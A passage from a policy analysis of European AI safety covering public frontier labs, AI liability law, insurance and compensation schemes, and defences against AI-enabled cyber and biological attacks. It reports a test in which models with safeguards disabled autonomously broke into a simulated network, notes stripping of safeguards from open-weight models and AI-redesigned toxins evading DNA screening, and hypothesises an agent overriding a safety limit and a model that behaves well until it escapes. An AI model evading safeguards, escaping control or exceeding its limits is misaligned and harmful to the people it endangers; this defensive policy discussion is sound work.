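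Open research could speed up the race in another way. If EFAI discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient and published it, companies with thirty times as many chips could use it within weeks and would get a more powerful model from it than EFAI could. A laboratory concerned with safety would need rules on which results to withhold, and these would be hard to reconcile with open science. CERN never had this problem because companies could not quickly turn its particle discoveries into products.

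Other critics expect the money to be wasted. In 2012 the French state committed €150 million to two companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, that were supposed to give France its own cloud services. Neither found many customers, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020. A late entrant in AI also has to keep spending to keep up, because a model can be out of date in months. Airbus, the example supporters of public investment usually cite, lost money for years before it overtook Boeing, but an airliner sells for decades. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) adds that the EU makes its funding decisions on AI far less openly than its laws, which makes waste harder to notice.

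These two objections are hard to hold together, because if a European laboratory stays far behind, the money may be wasted but OpenAI will not speed up in response, whereas if it catches up and adds to the race, the money will have bought something. A laboratory good enough to serve as a fallback but too small to worry the leading companies largely avoids both objections, though it would not give Europe much influence over how fast those companies move.

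Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capability", which covers activities with enormously different costs.

| What Europe could have | Rough cost | What it would do for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who test foreign models | Tens of millions of euros a year | Check companies' claims and detect dangerous abilities |
| A laboratory that trains models for research | From about €1 billion to €35 billion | Develop new safety methods and train experts |
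| A fallback model behind the frontier | Several billion euros, with regular updates | Make it easier to withdraw a foreign model |
| A developer that matches the leaders | About €800 billion over three years | Give Europe direct control over one frontier model |

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can do a lot with the first option without training its own models. The research laboratory and the fallback model also look worth their cost, provided somebody pays for the updates. The last option is much harder to defend as a safety measure, because Europe would control only one frontier model and the others could do just as much damage.

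The Commission has not chosen between these options. It reports that experts convened by its AI Office advised it both on building frontier AI in Europe and on strengthening Europe's ability to "access, choose, control and benefit from" any frontier model. Governments are now negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and will have to be more selective when they settle it. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October, 59 leaders from business and science warn that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035" and ask for more investment and simpler rules.

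The EU could also attach safety conditions to the budget. It could require anyone who trains a large model in a gigafactory to follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and could reserve a tenth of the computing time for research on controlling AI. With seven sites of 100,000 chips each, that would give safety researchers the equivalent of 70,000 chips, about six times as many as EFAI will have for all its work.

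## Making AI developers liable for harm

Safety conditions on gigafactories would affect only developers who want to train models there, but liability law applies to any company whose product injures someone in Europe, because the victim can sue for compensation. Damages go to the people who were hurt, unlike fines under the AI Act, which go into public funds. A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. French judges also don't have to consider the threat of American tariffs when they rule. But courts act only after the harm, so liability prevents accidents only if companies believe they will have to pay.

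### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Since 1985, France has applied something close to strict liability to drivers who injure pedestrians.

The choice between fault and strict liability affects whether companies release a product. Suppose a developer has done everything a court would expect of it, and its new model would earn €40 million but cause €60 million of harm on average. Under a fault rule the company pays nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability it would lose €20 million, so it waits. Supporters of strict liability think this matters most for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions are enough and a judge would struggle to say what a careful company would have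 done. Opponents point out that a model can bring benefits its developer can't charge for. If hospitals gain €100 million from the same model beyond what they pay for it, society loses when the company holds it back.

### Software as a product

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the old rules and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products the directive covers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that publishes free models to attract paying customers would probably not be exempt.

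A victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect, but does not have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer also remains responsible for updates, and for failing to supply them, as long as it controls the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers never gives up that control. *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français* (Kowalski, 2026), written for the Paris Bar, gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes long after its sale because of a faulty remote update.

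The directive covers some kinds of harm and leaves out others:

| Harm | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the defective product itself and to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used professionally |
| Financial loss without injury or damage | No |
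| Discrimination or breach of privacy | No |

The directive's exclusion of financial loss matters a good deal for AI agents, which increasingly handle money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their savings.

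Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it against OpenAI after the break-in of July 2026, even if the new rules had already applied. OpenAI would also have had a defence, because it had never put the model mainly responsible on the market. To claim compensation, Hugging Face would have to prove fault under ordinary national law.

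### Proving that the software was to blame

The biggest change for victims concerns evidence. If an AI agent controlling a family's heating overrides a safety limit and the house burns down, the family can't see the agent's logs or test results. Under the directive, if they present a plausible case, the judge can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the judge presumes that the product was defective.

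Kowalski describes two other ways to establish a defect without examining the software. The family can show that the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or that it broke a mandatory safety rule. The judge then presumes that the defect caused the fire if fires are typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the judge may then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

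The reference to mandatory safety rules connects liability to the AI Act. A company that ignores the Act's requirements for high-risk systems makes its victims' cases easier to win. But the AI Omnibus postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so victims of an accident before then will usually have to prove their case another way. It is less clear whether the duties for models with systemic risk count as product safety rules in this sense.

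Victims normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and they must sue within ten years of the product going on the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### Two defences for frontier developers

If a criminal exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the victims full compensation. No court has decided under the new rules whether this covers a model that guides someone through making a nerve agent. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and the developer would argue that its model supplied only information. The victims would answer that the model itself is the product, and that people are entitled to expect it to refuse such requests.

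The other defence is that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. This could excuse the accidents that people worried about frontier AI fear most, such as a model developing a dangerous ability that no test had revealed. A developer whose staff had warned of the problem could hardly use this defence, which gives victims another reason to ask for internal documents.

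France has more freedom here than in most other areas. It generally cannot make the directive's rules stricter, but governments may remove the scientific-knowledge defence for particular types of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate, after notifying the Commission. France already denies the defence to makers of products derived from the human body, such as blood. Removing it for models with systemic risk would have a considerable effect and require only a small amendment.

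### France and the deadline

French victims cannot rely on the directive against a private company until parliament has written it into the Civil Code. Parliament did not do this for the 1985 directive until 1998, ten years after the deadline.

In December 2025, Sacha Houlié, a member of parliament, asked the justice minister when France would transpose the EU's Product Liability Directive, and whether it would do so as part of the general reform of civil liability that French governments had promised since 2017 (*Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). By the end of that year, the government had introduced no legislation to transpose it. Rossi and Morales (2026), in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, expected a delay because of France's record and its unstable government. Germany already had a draft that copied the directive almost word for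 word.

The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris Bar in January 2026. Kowalski found that the draft followed the directive in most respects but did not mention medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data or the liability of companies that make software components. The last omission is the most important for frontier AI because most people use models inside another firm's product. Under the directive, they can sue both that firm and the model's developer if the model was the defective part. If the French text leaves this unclear, developers such as OpenAI or Mistral could dispute their liability for years.

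On 25 November 2026, ministers examined a bill adapting French law to EU rules on consumer protection, health and several other subjects, as the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026) records. The bill has 52 articles, and parliament has still not adopted the previous bill of this kind, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. The new bill was presented two weeks before the deadline and could not realistically become law in time, so in early December France looked set to miss the deadline again.

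Victims still have some legal recourse during the delay. French law already makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the French wording allows. A victim who loses out because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the French state. The uncertainty mainly concerns software, data and the new presumptions.

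### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside these product rules on 28 September 2022 (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*). The directive would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law, including victims of discrimination or financial loss. It would also have covered claims against companies that use AI, such as banks or employers, as well as those that develop it.

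Under the proposal, a judge could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the judge would also have presumed that this had influenced what the AI did, provided the link was reasonably likely. A rejected job applicant who showed that an employer had ignored the instructions for its screening software would not have had to explain how the software reached its decision, but she would still have had to prove that the employer was at fault. The Commission deferred strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the directive took effect.

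In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups had argued that the product liability rules and the AI Act were enough. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The announcement came in the same week that JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, which led critics to suspect American pressure. Henna Virkkunen denied this and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive.

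Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, called the decision a strategic mistake that would leave companies facing 27 sets of national rules. Consumer groups asked the Commission to prepare a new law. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and the EU still has no general liability law for AI, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Instead, national laws and courts are dividing responsibility case by case between those who design AI and those who use it, as LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* describes.

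Voss's objection about 27 sets of rules is only partly convincing. The proposal would have left each country's definition of fault in place, so companies would have faced different rules anyway. Victims lost more from the withdrawal than companies did, because the presumption would have helped them in cases that the product liability rules exclude.

### Proposals for strict liability

The European Parliament had asked for stronger rules in 2020. It wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a €2 million cap on compensation for deaths and injuries from one incident. That might be enough for a patient injured by a surgical robot, but a disaster would exhaust it almost at once.

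Two later studies for the Parliament proposed improvements to the Commission's text. In 2024, Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, proposed turning it into a regulation on software liability that would also cover general-purpose AI. In July 2025, the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. He argued that proving a defect or a fault costs so much that many victims with good claims would never sue. Under his proposal, a single party that controls the system and profits from it would pay the victim, and could then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

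Strict liability for high-risk systems would make small claims much simpler. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system would not need to find out whether the hospital, the software firm or the model's developer had made the mistake. But the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by how they are used, not by what the model can do. A firm that marks school exams with AI would be strictly liable, while the developer of a model that helped someone make a pathogen would not be, unless the model was part of a high-risk system. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, strict liability would also have to cover models with systemic risk.

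Such a change would almost certainly have to come from the EU, since France cannot make the product liability rules stricter by itself.

### When the developer can't pay

Even under perfect liability rules, nobody can collect more from a company than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a developer with €10 billion in assets releases a model with a 1% risk of causing €500 billion of damage, and that damage occurs, the developer can pay at most €10 billion of it.

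expected damage = 1% × €500 billion = €5 billion

most it can expect to pay = 1% × €10 billion = €0.1 billion

The company therefore bears only a fiftieth of the risk it creates. If a safeguard that removed the whole danger cost €1 billion, society would gain a net €4 billion, but the company would spend €1 billion to save €100 million. An executive who considered only the company's finances would refuse. If the victims also had only an even chance of proving their case, the safeguard would save the company only €50 million.

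Stricter rules cannot correct this, because once claims exceed €10 billion, covering financial losses as well changes how the victims share the money but not how much the developer pays.

The problem is smaller for the richest companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth well over €1 trillion, so in principle it could pay for a €500 billion disaster. Large companies therefore have a reason to put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets, and small developers with little to lose have an advantage. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, and there might be no courts to hear the claims.

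Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested charging companies extra for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, while they can still afford to pay. In the example, the extra charges would have to add €4.9 billion to the developer's expected costs. As the company can't pay more than €10 billion at once, such an accident would need to have about a 49% chance of happening. Dangers that often cause small accidents first might meet this condition, but a model that behaves well until it escapes would not. France would also have to change a basic principle of its law, because its courts award compensation only for actual loss.

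### Insurance, compensation funds and nuclear limits

The remedies most often proposed bring in money from someone other than the developer. They have very different effects on how careful it has reason to be. The table applies illustrative sums to the same 1% risk of €500 billion in damage:

| Arrangement | Available to victims | What the developer can expect to pay for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | €10 billion | €100 million |
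| Plus compulsory insurance of €20 billion, priced according to risk | €30 billion | €300 million |
| Plus a €50 billion fund, paid for by a flat levy | €60 billion | €100 million, and a levy that is the same however careful it is |
| Liability capped at €700 million, as for French nuclear operators | €0.7 billion | €7 million |

Compulsory insurance is the only one of these that gives the developer more reason to be careful. An insurer that stands to lose €20 billion will want to inspect the model and can charge less if it finds good safeguards. American insurers did this with steam boilers in the 19th century, when explosions killed hundreds of people, and their inspectors became an important part of boiler safety.

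But insurers set prices from experience, and they have none with AI catastrophes. If ten companies operate for three years without one, those 30 company-years show with 95% confidence only that each company's yearly risk is below about 10%. An insurer could not tell from this record whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%, so it would not know whether to charge €200 million or €20 million. Insurers do cover new satellites and terrorism using expert judgment, but they limit how much they can lose.

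Insurers also prefer risks that do not all occur at once. Car accidents in Lille and Marseille are independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 several insurers, including WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers could not fully cover the €500 billion in the example anyway, because it would use up most of the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

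France has a partial solution for cases where insurers refuse cover. Builders must insure the soundness of their work for ten years, and if no insurer will cover them, a public body can set a price and require one to do so. Under a similar system for AI, officials would have to guess the price. To avoid overburdening smaller developers, the required cover should probably depend on how dangerous a model is, not only on its training compute.

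A compensation fund is better at helping victims quickly. Since 1986, France has paid victims of terrorism from a fund financed by a small charge on property insurance contracts, and they do not have to sue anyone. An AI fund could pay victims even if nobody identified the model that a group of hackers had used. But if ten developers each paid €500 million a year, the fund would take a century to collect €500 billion. A fund that is too small may be unable to pay victims in full. After the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, the international oil pollution fund at first paid victims only half of their approved claims, because total claims risked exceeding the money available.

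As the table shows, a flat levy does not encourage developers to take more care. A levy based on risk would, but setting it requires data that insurers also need and that is missing.

Proving what caused the harm is as hard with insurance as in ordinary claims, because an insurer pays only if its client is liable. An attacker may have used three models, including a downloaded one that left no logs with its developer. French courts faced a similar problem with women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, who often could not show which of two manufacturers had made it. In 2009 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled that each manufacturer had to prove it was not responsible. Applying this rule to AI would give developers a strong reason to keep good records, but it could also make an innocent company pay because its logs were incomplete.

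Nuclear liability law, one possible model for AI, makes the operator of a reactor the only party that victims can sue. The operator is strictly liable and must hold insurance or other financial security. In France it pays up to €700 million, and public money raises the total to €1.5 billion. The French nuclear safety institute estimated in 2013 that a major accident would cost about €430 billion, so the scheme would cover roughly a third of one percent of that. Making one party solely liable would also suit AI less well, because if only the developer could be sued, a power company that gave an agent unsupervised control of the grid would have little reason to be careful.

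The American version is more promising. After a serious accident, all reactor owners have to contribute, which brings the total available for compensation to about $16 billion and gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. If nine other AI developers each owed up to €5 billion for a catastrophe that one company caused, victims would have €55 billion instead of €10 billion. If that company had a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe, the other nine would together face an expected loss of €450 million, and would probably insist on seeing its test results. Competition authorities would need to check that the developers did not use this power to keep newcomers out.

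Governments capped liability for nuclear accidents partly to persuade companies to build reactors, and they rely on licensing and inspection to keep the reactors safe. The EU does not license frontier models. If it capped developers' liability without also requiring a licence, the developer in the example would have even less reason to pay for the €1 billion safeguard than it has without a cap.

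## Preparing for attacks carried out with AI

Preparation makes hospitals, power companies and laboratories harder to attack with AI, whoever built the model, and so limits the damage when other measures fail. Liability law, for example, does little for the victims of an attacker who downloaded a model for free, removed its safeguards and ran it on rented computers. Testing models before release works only when European authorities can reach the developer.

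### Models that nobody can recall

The AI Act's duties cover open-weight models with systemic risk, but a fine cannot recall a model once it has been released. Thousands of versions of open-weight models without safeguards are already free to download from Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Users also sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further.

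CFG cites an estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. If a developer offers a dangerous new model only to vetted customers, defenders may therefore have about three months to repair their systems before anyone can download a similar model. The lag for a particular dangerous ability may be longer or shorter.

CFG also wants common release standards that would require stronger evidence of safety for more capable models before developers publish their weights. Each developer now decides alone. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for extra tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. Shared standards would improve on this, but a company with little business in Europe could ignore them.

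### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to compromise a simulated company network without human help. The institute had built the network, called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber agency. According to the paper, the network had stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its designers had not planted a way in.

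GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the summer, never succeeded. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

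The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. Its success rate on other networks can't be inferred from these runs. The price may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 an attempt, a gang could attack a thousand companies for $168,000, and ransomware gangs have collected far more than that from a single victim.

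The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary ChatGPT customer could do. But it is a fair guide to what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, since anyone can remove its safeguards.

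The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the NCSC wants them to reassess their resilience now.

By then the European Commission had itself been attacked. On 22 October it detected what its spokesman called an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). It was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform, and disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Martin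 (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. Losing access to patient records for that long would be more serious for a hospital, because patients could die.

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributes their low cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It stresses that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Zero Energy suggests that this may change, because the models it describes found attack routes that nobody had planted. For now, organisations can still stop many real attacks by fixing known weaknesses, which they should have done anyway.

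### The Commission's Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 7 July. It is a communication, so it creates no new legal duties. It builds on laws that already require essential services to manage cyber risks, and on the Cyber Resilience Act, which will fully apply to makers of software and connected devices from 11 December 2027. The plan lists nine key actions, five of them due by the end of 2026.

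| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered attacks from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better systems for reporting and repairing software flaws | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| A blueprint for European access to restricted AI models | End of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | End of 2026 |
| A trial campaign to repair critical open-source software | End of 2026 |
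| A Grand Challenge to develop AI that helps repair flaws | End of 2026 |
| Training modules for cybersecurity staff | End of 2026 |
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 |
| Use of the EU's AI Factories (public computing centres) for cyber defence | None |

The open-source campaign and the Grand Challenge address what seems to be the worst problem. The Commission writes that AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them, which favours attackers. It cites industry figures that 98% of software codebases contain open-source code, and that about 80% of those in critical infrastructure have a high-risk or critical flaw. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code. Under the campaign, governments and companies could sponsor a project by lending it skilled people or AI tools, which would help more than listing more flaws.

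The evaluation capacity would fill a different gap, since most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. France could contribute INESIA's experience of testing models on the Linux kernel and a replica road tunnel. But the Commission does not plan to set up this capacity until 2027, and going from Sol's failures on Zero Energy to a perfect score took a few months.

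The plan contains little new money. The main sum is about €200 million from existing EU research and digital programmes, to be spent by the end of the current budget in 2027. Cyber and AI companies can also compete for part of a €100 million investment in defence start-ups. The French government alone has set aside €130 million for defensive AI. The Commission says that European frontier models would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors, and it has only begun consulting on a fund to attract those investors.

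Until such models exist, Europe's defenders will depend on American ones. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the EU's plan as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The plan came out six days after Anthropic had restored the models it switched off in June. The access blueprint would set criteria for which European organisations should get restricted models, but providers would not have to follow it. It would also set out what the EU should do if a company or foreign government withdrew access, though officials could then only direct a hospital, for example, to a weaker model.

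Participants in the testing platform must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so a hospital that can't get Mythos won't be able to test it there either.

### Policies for five possible futures

The Commission designed its plan for dangers it could already see. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* asks which policies Europe would be glad to have whatever happens to AI. It uses five futures:

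- Plateau: progress slows, and capable open-weight models spread widely.
- Big AI: progress continues, but a few companies control the best models.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff: AI systems automate their own improvement, and progress accelerates sharply.

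Seven CFG staff members separately assessed more than forty policies. They scored how urgent each was, how likely politicians were to accept it and how hard it would be to carry out. They also noted where it would help or do harm, and each picked a top ten. CFG kept the twenty that did well across the futures.

AI-based cyber defence is clearly useful across the scenarios. In Arms Race and Takeoff, it protects against rapidly worsening attacks. In Big AI, it helps people respond to automated attacks that come too fast for them to handle alone. In Diplomacy, it protects the systems that countries use to check on one another. In Plateau, it is a cheap defence against many small attackers.

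A European ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, which is not among the twenty policies, would probably do badly in the evaluation. It might prevent some harm in the Takeoff scenario, but in Plateau it would deprive European companies of models that help them catch up, and in Big AI it would remove an alternative to the dominant providers. If at least three of the seven evaluators saw serious drawbacks of this kind, CFG would mark the policy as potentially controversial, though that would not automatically exclude it.

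The method avoids relying on a single forecast, but it may undervalue measures for the worst case. A policy that scores 6 out of 10 in all five futures would total 30 points, while one that scores 10 in Takeoff and 2 in each of the others would total 18. A government that thought most of the catastrophic risk lay in Takeoff might reasonably prefer the second. The scores also come from colleagues at one think tank, and CFG acknowledges that they are partly subjective.

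CFG divides the twenty policies into three pillars: building Europe's economic capacity, defending its digital sovereignty and leading on global governance. It calls six very urgent. Three of these would build economic capacity: a single capital market, AI experts in government who are paid close to industry rates, and zones where data centres get permits quickly. The other three are AI-based cyber defence for critical infrastructure, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety.

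CFG wants the degree of European control over AI models used in cyber defence to depend on the risk. The most sensitive uses would need a model that Europe controls from the training data onwards. Routine work could use a commercial model, so town halls would not be forced to use a weaker European product. Larger countries would share their defences with smaller ones, because attackers can get into a connected network through its weakest member.

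High-security data centres are among the twenty proposals, but not among the six most urgent. CFG suggests that countries such as France and Germany build medium-sized ones for intelligence, defence and critical infrastructure. They would meet the third or fourth of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation. The third level requires resisting organised criminals, and the fourth requires resisting the routine operations of the most capable states. Such a centre could also provide computing power in a crisis. But if American models were cut off again, it would be of limited use unless Europe had a good model to run there, either its own or a downloaded one.

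Researchers are trying to develop safeguards for open models that still work after further training. Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, make a model "unlearn" information about pathogens, or train it so that attempts to remove its safeguards also damage its other abilities. All these methods are immature, and CFG accepts that they may never fully work. Even if they did, they would protect only future models whose developers chose to use them.

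### Orders for synthetic DNA

None of the twenty policies covers checks on DNA orders, one of the simplest defences against an engineered pandemic. The Commission's Action Plan doesn't cover them either, and mentions biology only in passing. Someone who wants to build a virus from a design needs its genetic material, and the easiest way to get it is to buy pieces from a company that makes DNA to order. Whichever AI model the customer used, the company can compare the order with the genomes of known pathogens and find out who the customer is.

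The danger already exists with current technology. In 2017, Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail from a German company. Their purpose was legitimate, but the work showed that a skilled team could rebuild such a virus for about $100,000. MIT researchers later ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

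EU law does not generally require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Many large suppliers do so voluntarily, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't. Exporters need a licence to send certain pathogen genes out of the EU, but that rule does little to control sales within it, such as from Germany to France.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal for an EU Biotech Act would require suppliers to screen for dangerous sequences, check that customers have a legitimate need for them and report suspicious requests. The proposal also covers benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Because it is a regulation, it would apply in France once adopted, without needing to be written into national law.

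France regulates dangerous biological material more tightly than DNA orders. Anyone who makes, holds, transfers or imports certain highly dangerous microbes and toxins, or some of their genetic material, needs permission from ANSM, the French medicines safety agency. An honest laboratory will apply for a permit, but suppliers have no general duty to check every order for disguised sequences. France could probably introduce such a duty before the EU does, because the AI Act does not cover DNA sales. It would have to justify any obstacle to trade on public health grounds, and buyers could still order from suppliers elsewhere.

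Screening also has to be updated as AI improves. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. An attacker might also split an order among several suppliers so that each piece looked harmless, and the suppliers could detect this only by sharing records. CFG also suggests controlling the data needed to train a model for dangerous biological work. This data is often harder to obtain than the model itself.

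### Why defenders may still fall behind

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. CFG points out that attackers can ignore the purchasing rules, data protection and liability that slow defenders down. A criminal also loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, whereas a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent shuts down the wrong server. The hospital will therefore want a person to approve each step.

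This disadvantage remains even with better repair tools. When a software company publishes an update, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes this faster. A hospital that installs updates once a month leaves each published flaw open for about 15 days on average. Weekly updates would cut this to three or four days, but staff would have to check four times as often that nothing had broken. The head of the NCSC said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Action Plan recognises that installing the fixes is the harder part, but the guidance and training modules it offers will not give hospitals more technicians.

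That would take money, which is limited. By common estimates, the EU's main cybersecurity law covers about 160,000 organisations. If the €200 million for AI in cybersecurity were split equally among them, each would get €1,250. The money can therefore pay for developing tools but not for people to use them. It equals 1% of the €20 billion fund planned for AI gigafactories, and CFG complains that far more public money goes into computing and training models than into resilience. Moving a few percent of that fund to resilience would help defenders a lot with little effect on European AI development, and would not take money from schools, pensions or armies.

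Money for defensive tools can also help attackers. The NCSC says that criminals are using software designed for "red teaming", in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It names ARTEX as the most prominent example. It also says that attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere, which suggests that suppressing these tools would achieve little.

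The same problem may arise with the EU's Grand Challenge, because an AI system that repairs flaws usually has to find them first. The organisers could publish the part that writes repairs and give only vetted users the part that finds flaws and proves that an attack would work. Power companies and banks would pass such vetting easily. Volunteers who maintain open-source software would find it harder, since many work alone and some use pseudonyms, yet the Commission wants the repairs to start with their code.
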